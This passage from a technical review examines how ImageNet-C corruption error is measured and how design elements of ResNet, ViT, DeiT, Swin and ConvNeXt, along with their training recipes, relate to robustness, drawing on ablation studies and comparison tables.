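# Design elements of convolutional networks and vision transformers linked to lower corruption error

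## How corruption error is measured and which parts of a network are compared

An image classifier, today nearly always a neural network, assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list. Its corruption robustness is its ability to keep choosing the right label when noise, blur, bad weather or compression has degraded the picture. Researchers usually train and test these networks on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes with about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images. A network's clean accuracy is the share of uncorrupted validation images it labels correctly. A network with high clean accuracy can still label a sharp photograph correctly but mislabel a grainy or foggy copy of it.

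Convolutional networks, such as AlexNet (2012) and ResNet (2015), slide small filters across the image. Vision transformers, which date from 2020, cut the image into patches and combine information from all patches at once through an operation called self-attention. Around 2021, several groups reported that transformers lose less accuracy on corrupted images than convolutional networks do. Other researchers suspected that this advantage came mostly from simpler parts of the design or from how transformers are trained, rather than from self-attention. Settling this requires an agreed measure of corruption error and a clear list of the parts that differ between the networks.

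### The images of ImageNet-C

Nearly every study of network design and corruption error uses the ImageNet-C test set. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* by applying 15 simulated kinds of common damage to the ImageNet validation images. Three add noise: Gaussian noise, as in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, a coloured salt-and-pepper pattern. Four imitate the blur from an out-of-focus lens, frosted glass, a moving camera or a fast zoom. The four weather corruptions are snow, frost, fog and changed brightness, and the four digital ones are changed contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

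Each of the 15 programs runs at five severities, from barely visible to severe enough to ruin the image, so every photograph yields 75 corrupted copies. The programs also vary the damage between images where real damage would vary, so each image gets its own fog pattern. Hendrycks and Dietterich store the results as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a "Gaussian noise" image also contains slight JPEG damage. They ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, and they supply four others (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning. The benchmark measures average-case performance on damage that is not designed to fool a particular network, whereas research on adversarial examples studies attackers who search for the worst small change to an image.

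### From error rates to mCE

Let $E_{s,c}(f)$ be the share of images that network $f$ labels wrongly under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error for $c$ is the mean over the five severities:

$$E_c(f)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}(f)$$

The simplest summary is the plain average corruption error, the mean of these 15 numbers:

$$\text{plain average}(f)=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}E_c(f)$$

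Hendrycks and Dietterich preferred to correct for the fact that some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet gets 56.5% of the images wrong under changed brightness and 92.3% under impulse noise. They therefore divide each corruption error by AlexNet's error on the same corruption and average the ratios, which gives the mean corruption error, or mCE:

$$\text{mCE}(f)=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\frac{E_c(f)}{E_c(\text{AlexNet})}$$

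Papers report mCE as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better. Hendrycks and Dietterich use the name "Corruption Error" for the ratio for a single corruption, but here corruption error always means the undivided $E_c$. Any baseline would work, as they point out, and a baseline that gets everything wrong makes mCE equal to the plain average. Dividing by AlexNet's error changes the weights, so that one point of error counts for 1.77 points under brightness and 1.08 under impulse noise. The same reduction in error therefore lowers mCE more on corruptions where AlexNet makes fewer errors.

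A network can also have a low mCE merely because it is a better classifier overall. Relative mCE looks at the loss instead, by subtracting the clean error $E_{\text{clean}}$ first:

$$\text{relative mCE}(f)=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\frac{E_c(f)-E_{\text{clean}}(f)}{E_c(\text{AlexNet})-E_{\text{clean}}(\text{AlexNet})}$$

Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's error rises from 23.9% on clean images to about 70.9%, an increase of 47.0 points. AlexNet's rises from 43.5% to 88.6%, an increase of 45.1 points. The ratio of these increases is 1.04, or 104 as a percentage, which matches the figure Hendrycks and Dietterich report. Over all corruptions, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 and a relative mCE of 105.0. It makes far fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its accuracy drops slightly more between clean and corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded from this that robustness in itself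 had barely changed between the two networks.

Their other results already suggested that architecture could affect more than clean accuracy. DenseNet-121, in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers, has a higher clean error than ResNet-50 (25.6% against 23.9%) but a lower mCE (73.4 against 76.7) and a much lower relative mCE (92.8 against 105.0). The two networks differ in many ways, though, so this comparison cannot show which differences led to the lower corruption error.

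### Why 53.2 and 41.6 can describe the same network

Papers on this topic use both mCE and the plain average, and often label either one just "ImageNet-C", so their figures for the same network can differ. For example, *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) introduced ConvNeXt, a convolutional network made by giving a ResNet the design features of a transformer. It reports 53.2 on ImageNet-C for ConvNeXt-T, the smallest version, while *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) reports 41.6.

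The two groups almost certainly tested the same network, or one very like it. Both report 82.1% clean accuracy and 47.2% on ImageNet-R, a test set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. Only their ImageNet-C figures differ, and the ratio between them is 0.78, the same as for Swin-T, a transformer that confines attention to small windows. Liu and colleagues report 62.0 for Swin-T, and Wang and colleagues report 48.4.

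AlexNet's errors explain that ratio. Hendrycks and Dietterich list them for each corruption, and their mean over the 15 is 78.9%, so multiplying an mCE by 0.789 should give roughly the plain average. This gives 42.0 for ConvNeXt-T, against the reported 41.6, and 48.9 for Swin-T, against 48.4. The match cannot be exact because mCE divides a model's error by AlexNet's for each corruption before averaging. For ResNet-50, the plain average calculated from the published ratios for each corruption is about 61.0%, compared with 60.5% from multiplying its mCE by 0.789. Differences of about half a point in either direction are therefore to be expected. Liu and colleagues state that they report mCE. Wang and colleagues label their column only as ImageNet-C, with lower being better, but based on these calculations they almost certainly report the plain average.

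Wang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues report corruption error on different scales, so their figures can't be compared directly. In the tables of Wang and colleagues, which put both networks on one scale, ConvNeXt-T has an error 1.2 points lower than DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. Comparing their 42.8 for DeiT-S with the 53.2 that Liu and colleagues report for ConvNeXt-T would wrongly suggest that DeiT-S is more robust by over ten points.

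Studies that use the same formula can still differ in their test images and baselines. In the dataset's README, mirrored in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*, Hendrycks and Dietterich strongly prefer the stored JPEG files to corruptions computed afresh in memory, so that everyone tests on identical images. They also warn about baselines. Lopes and colleagues, who proposed a form of noise augmentation, reached an mCE of 74.3. That is 6.3 points better than their own ResNet-50 baseline of 80.6, but only 2.4 points better than the standard ResNet-50 of Hendrycks and Dietterich, which has an mCE of 76.7, so it is safest to compare figures from the same table.

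### ImageNet-C-bar, a check with other corruptions

Modern training uses data augmentation, which deliberately distorts the training images, and this can fit a network to a test set it never trained on. A distortion that resembles one of the 15 corruptions will lower the error on that corruption without making the network more robust in general. For example, Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both use RandAugment, whose distortions include changes to brightness and contrast, two of the ImageNet-C corruptions.

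Mintun, Kirillov and Xie built ImageNet-C-bar in 2021 to check whether gains on ImageNet-C depend on its choice of corruptions. It contains the ten corruptions that look least like those of ImageNet-C, according to *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023). Six are noise patterns: brown, blue, Perlin and plasma noise, a single-frequency pattern and concentric sine waves. The other four are a checkerboard, sparkles, inverse sparkles and the wavy light of caustic refraction. If a design change lowers the error on both test sets, its benefit is less likely to depend on which corruptions were chosen.

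Liu and colleagues report a corruption error of 40.0 for ConvNeXt-T on ImageNet-C-bar and an mCE of 53.2 on ImageNet-C. These figures are on different scales, so they don't show which test set is easier.

### Effective robustness

Networks with higher clean accuracy tend to do better on corrupted images as well, so a lower corruption error may be no more than a side effect of better classification. Relative mCE handles this crudely, since it assumes that a fair loss is a fixed number of points whatever the clean accuracy, and a network that does badly on clean images has less to lose. Taori and colleagues proposed a more careful correction in 2020, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They plot many ordinary models by clean accuracy and by accuracy on the shifted test set, fit a trend through them, and ask how far a new model lies above it:

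$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

Here $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy that the trend predicts for a model with clean accuracy $x$, and $\rho$ is the effective robustness. Taori and colleagues fit the line after converting each accuracy $a$ to its logit, $\log(a/(1-a))$, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, where a point of accuracy is harder to gain.

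This small example omits the transformation. From the published ratios, ResNet-18 classifies about 33% of the ImageNet-C images correctly at a clean accuracy of 69.8%, and ResNet-50 about 39% at 76.1%. The straight line through these two points rises by 0.95 points of corrupted accuracy per point of clean accuracy. Suppose a new network has 79% clean accuracy and 47% corrupted accuracy. The line predicts 41.8%, so its effective robustness is 5.2 points. For a second network with the same 47% but a clean accuracy of 83%, the line predicts 45.6%, so its effective robustness is 1.4 points. Both networks do equally well on corrupted images, but most of the second network's success follows from its higher clean accuracy.

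Two models are far too few to establish a trend. The result also depends on which baseline models are chosen. If they were all trained with the same older recipe, a new network can rise above the trend line through its training alone. Effective robustness is therefore useful for judging claims about changes to the training recipe, but it cannot by itself show that a part of the architecture caused the improvement.

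### The parts of a ResNet, a ViT and a ConvNeXt

All three networks turn an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of positions, each holding a list of numbers called channels. They pass this grid, the feature map, through a stack of similar blocks, average the result over the positions (the original ViT instead uses the output at one extra, learned position) and compute a score for every class. Nearly all the differences of interest are in how the networks create the grid and what happens inside a block. The three versions in the table require similar amounts of computation, between 4.1 and 4.6 billion arithmetic operations per image, and have 22 to 29 million weights.

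| Part | ResNet-50 | ViT-S, patch size 16 | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stem | 7×7 convolution with stride 2, then 3×3 max pooling with stride 2 | 16×16 convolution with stride 16 | 4×4 convolution with stride 4 |
| Grid size | 56, 28, 14, 7 positions per side | 14 throughout | 56, 28, 14, 7 |
| Blocks | 3, 4, 6, 3 | 12 | 3, 3, 9, 3 |
| Token mixer | 3×3 convolution | self-attention over all patches | 7×7 depthwise convolution |
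| Activations per block | 3 ReLU | 1 GELU | 1 GELU |
| Normalizations per block | 3 batch | 2 layer | 1 layer |
| Downsampling between stages | stride 2 inside the first block | none | separate 2×2 convolution with stride 2 |

The stem is the first few layers, which shrink the image to a smaller grid. A convolution computes each output from a small window of the input, and its stride is the distance the window moves between outputs. In ResNet-50 the window is 7 pixels wide and moves by 2, so neighbouring windows overlap. A max pooling layer then keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. ViT and ConvNeXt have a patchify stem, whose stride equals its window width, so each pixel enters exactly one patch. P16 stands for patches of 16 by 16 pixels and P4 for patches of 4 by 4. A convolutional stem reaches the same grid size through several small overlapping convolutions with stride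 2.

After the stem, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T have four stages. Each new stage halves the grid's height and width and doubles the number of channels, so early blocks process fine detail and late blocks process a coarse summary. ViT has a single stage, and all its blocks work on the same 14×14 grid.

Every block mixes information between positions and between channels, then adds the result to its input through a residual connection. In ResNet-50, a 1×1 convolution first cuts the number of channels to a quarter, a 3×3 convolution then combines each position with its eight neighbours while also mixing channels, and another 1×1 convolution restores the original number. A ViT block mixes positions with self-attention and, separately, mixes the channels at each position with an MLP, a two-layer network four times wider in the middle than at its ends.

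The token mixer is the operation that combines positions, a token being the list of channels at one position. In self-attention each token $i$ produces three vectors, a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and its output is

$$z_i=\sum_j \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of the keys and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The weights depend on the image, and any patch can draw on any other in a single step. A convolution applies the same learned weights at every position of every image and reaches only as far as its kernel, the window of weights. ConvNeXt keeps the convolution but makes it depthwise, so that each channel has its own filter and ignores the others. An ordinary 7×7 convolution from 96 channels to 96 channels needs 451,584 weights, and the depthwise version needs 4,704.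 This saving is what makes large kernels affordable. Two 1×1 convolutions then mix the channels, widening them fourfold and narrowing them again, much as the MLP does in ViT.

Activation functions between these layers keep the network from collapsing into one linear operation. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and GELU is a smoother variant. ResNet-50 has an activation function after every convolution, while ViT and ConvNeXt have only one per block, between the two channel-mixing layers.

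Normalization layers keep activations in a workable range. Each subtracts a mean $\mu$, divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a learned scale and shift. The variants differ in which values they use to compute $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Batch normalization (BN) computes them for each channel over all positions and all images in a training batch, and at test time uses averages stored during training. Layer normalization (LN) uses only the features of a single image, and in ViT and ConvNeXt only the channels at a single position. Group normalization (GN) also stays within one image but computes them separately for groups of channels. A corrupted image can have statistics quite unlike the stored averages, so the choice of normalization could plausibly affect corruption error.

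The last item is downsampling, which shrinks the grid from one stage to the next. ResNet-50 does this inside the first block of the second, third and fourth stages, where the 3×3 convolution moves two positions at a time. ConvNeXt uses a separate layer, with layer normalization before it. When Liu and colleagues first tried separate layers without the extra normalization, training diverged.

### Training recipes and ablations

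Networks with the same architecture can differ greatly depending on their training recipe, meaning the data, the augmentation, the regularization (measures against memorizing the training images), the optimizer and the number of epochs, or passes through the training set. Liu and colleagues trained an unmodified ResNet-50 the way vision transformers are trained. They extended training from 90 epochs to 300, changed the optimizer, and added several augmentations, including Mixup, which blends two training images, and CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another. Clean accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.8%. The architectural changes that then turned ResNet-50 into ConvNeXt-T raised it to 82.0%, so the recipe contributed 2.7 points and the redesign 3.2.

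The training recipe may matter even more for corruption error. Hendrycks and Dietterich's ResNet-50 has a plain average corruption error of about 61%, while the ResNet-50 that Wang and colleagues trained with the 300-epoch DeiT recipe has 51.2%. The figures come from different papers, so part of the ten-point gap may have other causes, but it exceeds the 8.4-point gap between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S when Wang and colleagues train both the same way. Comparing an old ResNet with a new transformer, each trained with its own recipe, can therefore hardly separate the effect of architecture from that of training.

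An ablation tries to isolate one cause by changing or removing a single component and keeping the rest fixed, which is why Wang and colleagues hold the training recipe constant. Keeping everything else fixed is hard because the parts of a network depend on one another. When Wang and colleagues enlarge the patches in the stem, the grid shrinks and the network needs less computation, so they also change the strides of later stages and add blocks to the third stage to keep the amount of computation the same. They therefore measure the combined effect of these changes.

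Liu and colleagues ran a cumulative ablation, in which each change stays in place while they test the next. The effect attributed to a change in this design can depend on which steps are counted. Switching to depthwise convolutions lowered clean accuracy from 79.5% to 78.3% but nearly halved the computation. Widening the network from 64 to 96 channels then raised accuracy to 80.5%, with more computation than before the switch. Depthwise convolution therefore lowers accuracy by 1.2 points if only the first step is counted, but raises it by 1.0 if both are. Each effect also depends on the changes already made, so a different order might have given different numbers.

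Random variation between training runs makes small effects hard to detect in an ablation. Liu and colleagues trained each version three times from different random starting points. The patchify stem raised clean accuracy by 0.15 points, with a standard deviation of 0.18 between runs, so its effect can't be distinguished from zero. Wang and colleagues also trained their final networks three times and found standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.6 points in corruption error. A half-point gap between two single runs may therefore be due to chance.

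## Convolutional networks against transformers under one training recipe

In 2021 Bhojanapalli and colleagues reported that vision transformers, when pretrained on a large enough dataset, were considerably more robust than convolutional networks to common image corruptions. Shao and colleagues reported a similar advantage under adversarial attack. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that both groups had by default compared ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights, to ViT-B, which has about 86 million. The networks also differed in training data, epochs and augmentation, and neither group did much to measure the effect of those differences. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, found a similar flaw in a study by Morrison and colleagues. Its transformers were pretrained on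 ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images, while its convolutional networks were trained on only the usual 1.2 million.

### ResNet-50 against DeiT-S

Bai and colleagues compared two networks of similar size, ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, which has about 22 million weights. They trained both on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs and got almost the same clean accuracy, 76.9% and 76.8%. They initially used different recipes. Vision transformers overfit without strong augmentation, so they trained DeiT-S with RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix. They also used AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. They trained ResNet-50 with its traditional recipe, which uses the simpler SGD optimizer and none of these augmentations.

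On ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 had an error of 57.9 and DeiT-S had 48.0. Bai and colleagues call this measure mCE, but it is almost certainly the plain average error, since 57.9 is far below the standard ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7. Their later figure of 42.8 for a DeiT-S trained for 300 epochs also matches that of Wang and colleagues.

To find out how much of the 9.9-point gap came from training, they then changed ResNet-50's recipe one element at a time. The learning-rate schedule sets how the optimizer's steps shrink during training, either in sudden drops ("step") or smoothly ("cosine").

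| Network | Optimizer and schedule | Augmentation | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | SGD, step | none | 76.9 | 57.9 |
| ResNet-50 | SGD, cosine | none | 77.4 | 56.9 |
| ResNet-50 | AdamW, cosine | none | 76.4 | 59.3 |
| ResNet-50 | SGD, cosine | RandAugment, CutMix | 76.7 | 56.3 |
| ResNet-50 | SGD, cosine | Mixup, CutMix | 77.1 | 55.1 |
| ResNet-50 | SGD, cosine | all three | 76.4 | 54.0 |
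| ResNet-50 | SGD, cosine | RandAugment, Mixup | 75.7 | 52.3 |
| ResNet-50 | AdamW, cosine | all three | 76.3 | 55.6 |
| DeiT-S | AdamW, cosine | all three | 76.8 | 48.0 |

The last two rows of the table use the same recipe, and DeiT-S leads by 7.6 points. But this recipe was developed for transformers, and AdamW makes ResNet-50 worse. If each network gets its best recipe in the table, the lead shrinks to 4.3 points. Training both networks with the same recipe can therefore favor one of them.

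Tuning the training recipe removed 5.6 of the 9.9 points of corruption error separating ResNet-50 from the transformer, so Bai and colleagues' conclusion that the recipe is not the key to the gap seems too strong for this metric. Still, no recipe they tried closed the gap completely. They also picked the best ResNet-50 by its results on the robustness test sets themselves, which favours the ResNet, so careless tuning is unlikely to explain the remaining 4.3 points. The winning recipe lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy to 75.7%.

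### Longer training and larger networks

Pinto and colleagues criticized the shortened training, which weakens the transformer. DeiT-S normally trains for 300 epochs and reaches about 80% clean accuracy, three points more than in the table above. Bai and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection by also training both families with the full 300-epoch DeiT recipe.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption error (%) |
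|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.1 | 50.3 |
| DeiT-S | 79.9 | 42.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 80.2 | 45.8 |
| DeiT-B | 81.8 | 38.0 |
| ResNet-200 | 82.1 | 40.8 |

DeiT-S now has a corruption error 7.5 points lower than that of ResNet-50, which is the same size. Bai and colleagues call this comparison unfair because DeiT-S is also 1.8 points more accurate on clean images. They prefer to compare it with ResNet-101, which has about twice as many weights as DeiT-S and nearly the same clean accuracy. The gap in corruption error is then 3.0 points, and DeiT-B's error is 2.8 points lower than ResNet-200's.

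The three ResNets can also serve as a small baseline for effective robustness. A straight line between ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 predicts that a network with DeiT-S's clean accuracy will classify 53.6% of the corrupted images correctly. DeiT-S classifies 57.2% correctly, so its effective robustness is 3.6 points. The same calculation between ResNet-101 and ResNet-200 also gives 3.6 points for DeiT-B. The two estimates agree, though they rest on only three ResNets. About half of the 7.5-point lead at equal size is therefore associated with better clean accuracy, and the rest is effective robustness.

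### Distillation and a hybrid network

Bai and colleagues used knowledge distillation to test whether the advantage of DeiT-S came from something it had learned and could pass on. In distillation, a "student" network trains to reproduce the probabilities that a "teacher" network assigns to the classes. They ran the test in both directions with the 100-epoch networks, and each student's corruption error stayed close to what its architecture reached without a teacher. With DeiT-S as its teacher, ResNet-50 had an error of 54.2, which is 1.4 points better than under the same recipe without a teacher but 6.2 points worse than DeiT-S. With ResNet-50 as its teacher, DeiT-S had an error of 49.3, which is 1.3 points worse than on its own but 6.3 points better than its teacher.

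They took this as a sign that the robustness of DeiT-S comes from the transformer's design. The test does support a role for architecture, but the student is trained to imitate the teacher only on training images, not on foggy or noisy ones. That could partly explain a failure to pass on robustness.

Wang and colleagues repeated the test with DeiT-S as the teacher and eight convolutional students, four ordinary and four with design features borrowed from transformers. Distillation changed each student's corruption error by at most 1.1 points. The ordinary students had errors of 47.9 to 50.8, well above DeiT-S's 42.8. The modified students, which contain no self-attention, had slightly lower errors than DeiT-S, at 41.0 to 42.4. Architecture again affected corruption error much more than the teacher did.

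The other argument for attention came from a hybrid network of about 21 million weights. Bai and colleagues fed the output of a late stage of ResNet-18 into a small DeiT and trained the network with the DeiT recipe. Its accuracy was 1.1 percentage points higher than ResNet-50's on ImageNet-A and 2.5 points higher on Stylized-ImageNet. ImageNet-A consists of photographs selected because ResNets misclassify them, and Stylized-ImageNet consists of pictures with their natural textures replaced, so the gains they cite for the hybrid are not on corrupted images. DeiT-S did better than the hybrid.

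Bai and colleagues concluded from these experiments that "self-attention-like architectures" are the key to robustness on such test sets. But besides using attention, the hybrid's transformer blocks have fewer activation and normalization layers than ResNet blocks, use GELU instead of ReLU, and mix positions and channels separately. The comparison of the hybrid with DeiT-S is just as ambiguous, because the hybrid has ResNet-18's early layers where DeiT-S has a patchify stem. Either more attention or the different stem could explain why DeiT-S is better.

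Their experiments on adversarial attacks show that one small part can account for a gap between whole networks. They trained both networks on attacked images, a standard defence, and then measured accuracy under a strong attack. ResNet-50 reached 32.3% and DeiT-S 40.3%. Replacing ReLU with GELU in ResNet-50 raised its accuracy to 40.3%, closing a gap that a reader might well have credited to attention. Corruption error may not respond to the same change, but a comparison of ResNet-50 with DeiT-S can't rule out an equally simple cause.

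### Published checkpoints and the "no clear winner" result

Pinto and colleagues instead compared networks trained with their own individual recipes. They argued that forcing one recipe on both families can harm the performance of either, and that someone choosing a network for practical use wants to see each at its best. They took the checkpoints (stored weights) from the timm library. Their main comparison covers 13 networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet. The nine convolutional networks are six versions of BiT (a family of ResNet variants) and three sizes of ConvNeXt. The four transformers are two sizes of ViT and two of Swin.

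They also object to matching networks by number of weights. ViT-L/32 and ViT-L/16 differ only in patch size and have 307 and 305 million weights, but ViT-L/32 needs about 15 billion operations per image and ViT-L/16 about 61 billion. This objection is weaker against the main comparison of Bai and colleagues, since ResNet-50 and DeiT-S also need similar amounts of computation.

The tests did not include ImageNet-C. They covered four other kinds of shift (ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, sketches, and a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set), the detection of images from unknown classes, and calibration, which is the agreement between a network's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. On the four shifted sets, the fairest pair is ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, with 196 and 195 million weights:

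| Test set | ConvNeXt-L accuracy (%) | Swin-L accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 64.6 | 64.2 |
| ImageNet-A (hard photographs) | 58.2 | 59.5 |
| ImageNet-V2 (new test images) | 76.8 | 76.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50.1 | 48.9 |

Pinto and colleagues found no clear winner between convolutional networks and transformers because the differences were about a point and went in both directions. In detecting unknown classes, ViT-L/16 scored 90.6 and the largest ConvNeXt 90.0, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. ViT had the lowest calibration error on ordinary images, and Swin-L had the lowest on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

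They also tested whether attention keeps a network from relying on shortcuts. They joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, which is harder to classify, so that either half was enough to tell two classes apart. After fine-tuning, they replaced one half with random content. With the photograph randomized, 12 of the 13 networks still scored above 99%. With the digit randomized, the same 12 fell to about 48%, which is chance level. The exception, ViT-L/16, scored 95.7% and 52.8%, so it too relied almost entirely on the digit, and global attention did not lead the transformers to use the whole picture.

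One of their side experiments showed that preparing the test images differently can reverse the order of a convolutional network and a transformer, which matters when comparing published checkpoints. They had resized every test image to 256 pixels and cut out the central 224 for all networks. When they switched to the preprocessing that timm recommends for each network, the largest BiT gained 6.3 points of clean accuracy. The smallest BiT rose from 11.0% to 26.9% on ImageNet-A and overtook ViT-B/16, which fell from 24.2% to 23.3%.

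Other comparisons of many published networks deserve similar caution. Rahman and Lee (2023), in *Out of Distribution Performance of State of Art Vision Model*, describe a unified training set-up for 58 networks but used pretrained weights for most of them. Their ConvNeXt entry probably mixes results from two networks. Its clean accuracy of 87.8% is the figure Liu and colleagues report for the largest ConvNeXt, trained with extra data, while its 35.8% on ImageNet-A matches what Pinto and colleagues measured for the much smaller ConvNeXt-B, trained without extra data.

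### ConvNeXt's results by size and training data

Liu and colleagues report corruption error for several sizes of ConvNeXt in a table whose last two columns are on different scales. RVT is a vision transformer whose designers changed it specifically for robustness.

| Network | Training data and image size | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE, ImageNet-C | Error, ImageNet-C-bar (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 224 | 76.1 | 76.7 | 57.7 |
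| Swin-T | ImageNet, 224 | 81.2 | 62.0 | not reported |
| RVT-S | ImageNet, 224 | 81.9 | 49.4 | 37.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T | ImageNet, 224 | 82.1 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Swin-B | ImageNet, 224 | 83.4 | 54.4 | not reported |
| RVT-B | ImageNet, 224 | 82.6 | 46.8 | 30.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet, 224 | 83.8 | 46.8 | 34.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-22K, 384 | 86.8 | 43.1 | 30.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-22K, 384 | 87.5 | 40.2 | 29.9 |
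| ConvNeXt-XL | ImageNet-22K, 384 | 87.8 | 38.8 | 27.1 |

The ResNet-50 row is for the old network trained for 90 epochs, so the gap between it and ConvNeXt-T comes from both a new training recipe and a new architecture. Based on an approximate comparison across papers, each accounts for about half of the gap, or roughly ten points of plain average error.

ConvNeXt's lead over Swin is easier to interpret because both families train for 300 epochs with similar augmentation. ConvNeXt-T has an mCE 8.8 points lower than Swin-T, and ConvNeXt-B is 7.6 points lower than Swin-B, although clean accuracy differs by less than one point in each pair. Moving from the T to the B version has a similarly large effect, lowering mCE by 6.4 points for ConvNeXt and 7.6 for Swin. Comparing a small network from one family with a large one from the other could therefore greatly shrink or widen the gap between them.

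RVT-S, however, has a lower error than ConvNeXt-T on both test sets. RVT-B ties with ConvNeXt-B on ImageNet-C, but its error is 3.6 points lower on ImageNet-C-bar, which has less familiar corruptions, despite its lower clean accuracy. In the same table, then, one transformer family does clearly worse than ConvNeXt and another does as well or better.

The rows with ImageNet-22K, another name for ImageNet-21K, don't isolate the benefit of extra data. For ConvNeXt-B, the mCE falls from 46.8 to 43.1, but the image size also rises from 224 to 384 pixels, which triples the computation.

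### Swin-T, ConvNeXt-T and DeiT-S on one scale

Liu and colleagues do not list DeiT in that table. Wang and colleagues do test it alongside Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T.

| Network | Token mixer | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption error (%) | Recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 7×7 depthwise convolution | 82.1 | 41.6 | probably its own |
| DeiT-S | attention over all patches | 79.8 | 42.8 | DeiT, 300 epochs |
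| Swin-T | attention within 7×7 windows | 81.4 | 48.4 | probably its own |
| ResNet-50 | 3×3 convolution | 78.4 | 51.2 | DeiT, 300 epochs |

Wang and colleagues probably used the published weights of ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T. If so, only DeiT-S and ResNet-50 share a recipe exactly, and the 1.2-point gap between ConvNeXt-T and DeiT-S is too small to rank them with confidence. Swin-T does worse than ConvNeXt-T by 6.8 points, which clearly shows that an attention-based network can do worse than a convolutional one of the same size.

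The presence of attention does not separate the better networks from the worse ones either, since the order from best to worst is convolution, attention, attention, convolution. DeiT-S and Swin-T both rely on self-attention but differ by 5.6 points, and the one with lower clean accuracy has the lower corruption error. They differ in the reach of their attention, in patch width (16 pixels in DeiT-S, 4 in Swin-T) and in whether the grid shrinks from stage to stage. Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T are more alike, with the same stem, grid sizes and channel counts. But besides the token mixer, they differ in depth (12 blocks against 18), in the number of normalization layers per block and in details of training. Every pair in the table differs in several ways at once, so the measured gap can't be attributed to any single design element.

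The ranking also depends on whether models are compared at similar computation or similar clean accuracy. ConvNeXt-T is much better than ResNet-50 at similar computation. ResNet-200 is closer to ConvNeXt-T in clean accuracy, at 81.7%, and Wang and colleagues report a corruption error of 42.2 for it, hardly different from ConvNeXt-T's 41.6. However, ResNet-200 needs more than three times as much computation. The transformer DeiT-B, with 81.8% clean accuracy, has a corruption error of 37.9, about four points lower than both of these convolutional networks.

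A network can have that advantage without attention, however. One of the enlarged ResNets that Wang and colleagues built with design features from transformers uses no attention and has 81.9% clean accuracy and a corruption error of 35.1. They trained it with ConvNeXt's recipe, and report that the DeiT recipe brought no significant improvement. At least part of what makes DeiT-B more robust than ResNet-200 must therefore come from features that a convolutional network can adopt.

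## Ablations of the input stem and patch size

Wang and colleagues built ResNets without attention that combine three features taken from transformers. One of these ResNets had a lower corruption error than DeiT-B. Before combining the features, Wang and colleagues tested each one separately, beginning with the patchify stem. They used the same set-up to test kernel size and the activation and normalization layers.

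### Four convolutional networks matched to DeiT-S

ResNet-50's blocks were replaced with four other kinds, so that the findings would not depend on the details of one block. All four mix positions with a 3×3 depthwise convolution. ResNet-DW keeps ResNet-50's order, which narrows the channels before the filter and widens them afterwards. The three "inverted" blocks widen the channels fourfold in the middle, as a transformer's MLP does, and differ in where they put the depthwise convolution.

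| Network | Position of the depthwise convolution | Operations (billions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none (ordinary 3×3 convolution) | 4.1 | 78.4 | 51.2 |
| ResNet-DW | between narrowing and widening | 4.8 | 79.7 | 50.1 |
| ResNet-Inverted-DW | between widening and narrowing | 4.6 | 80.0 | 47.7 |
| ResNet-Up-Inverted-DW | before widening, as in ConvNeXt | 4.7 | 79.7 | 47.9 |
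| ResNet-Down-Inverted-DW | after narrowing | 4.5 | 79.6 | 49.0 |
| DeiT-S | none (self-attention) | 4.6 | 79.8 | 42.8 |

Depthwise convolutions need so little computation that swapping them in alone would have left the new networks much smaller than DeiT-S. Wang and colleagues therefore widened the four stages from 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels to 96, 192, 384 and 768, then adjusted the number of blocks in the third stage until each network needed about as many operations as DeiT-S.

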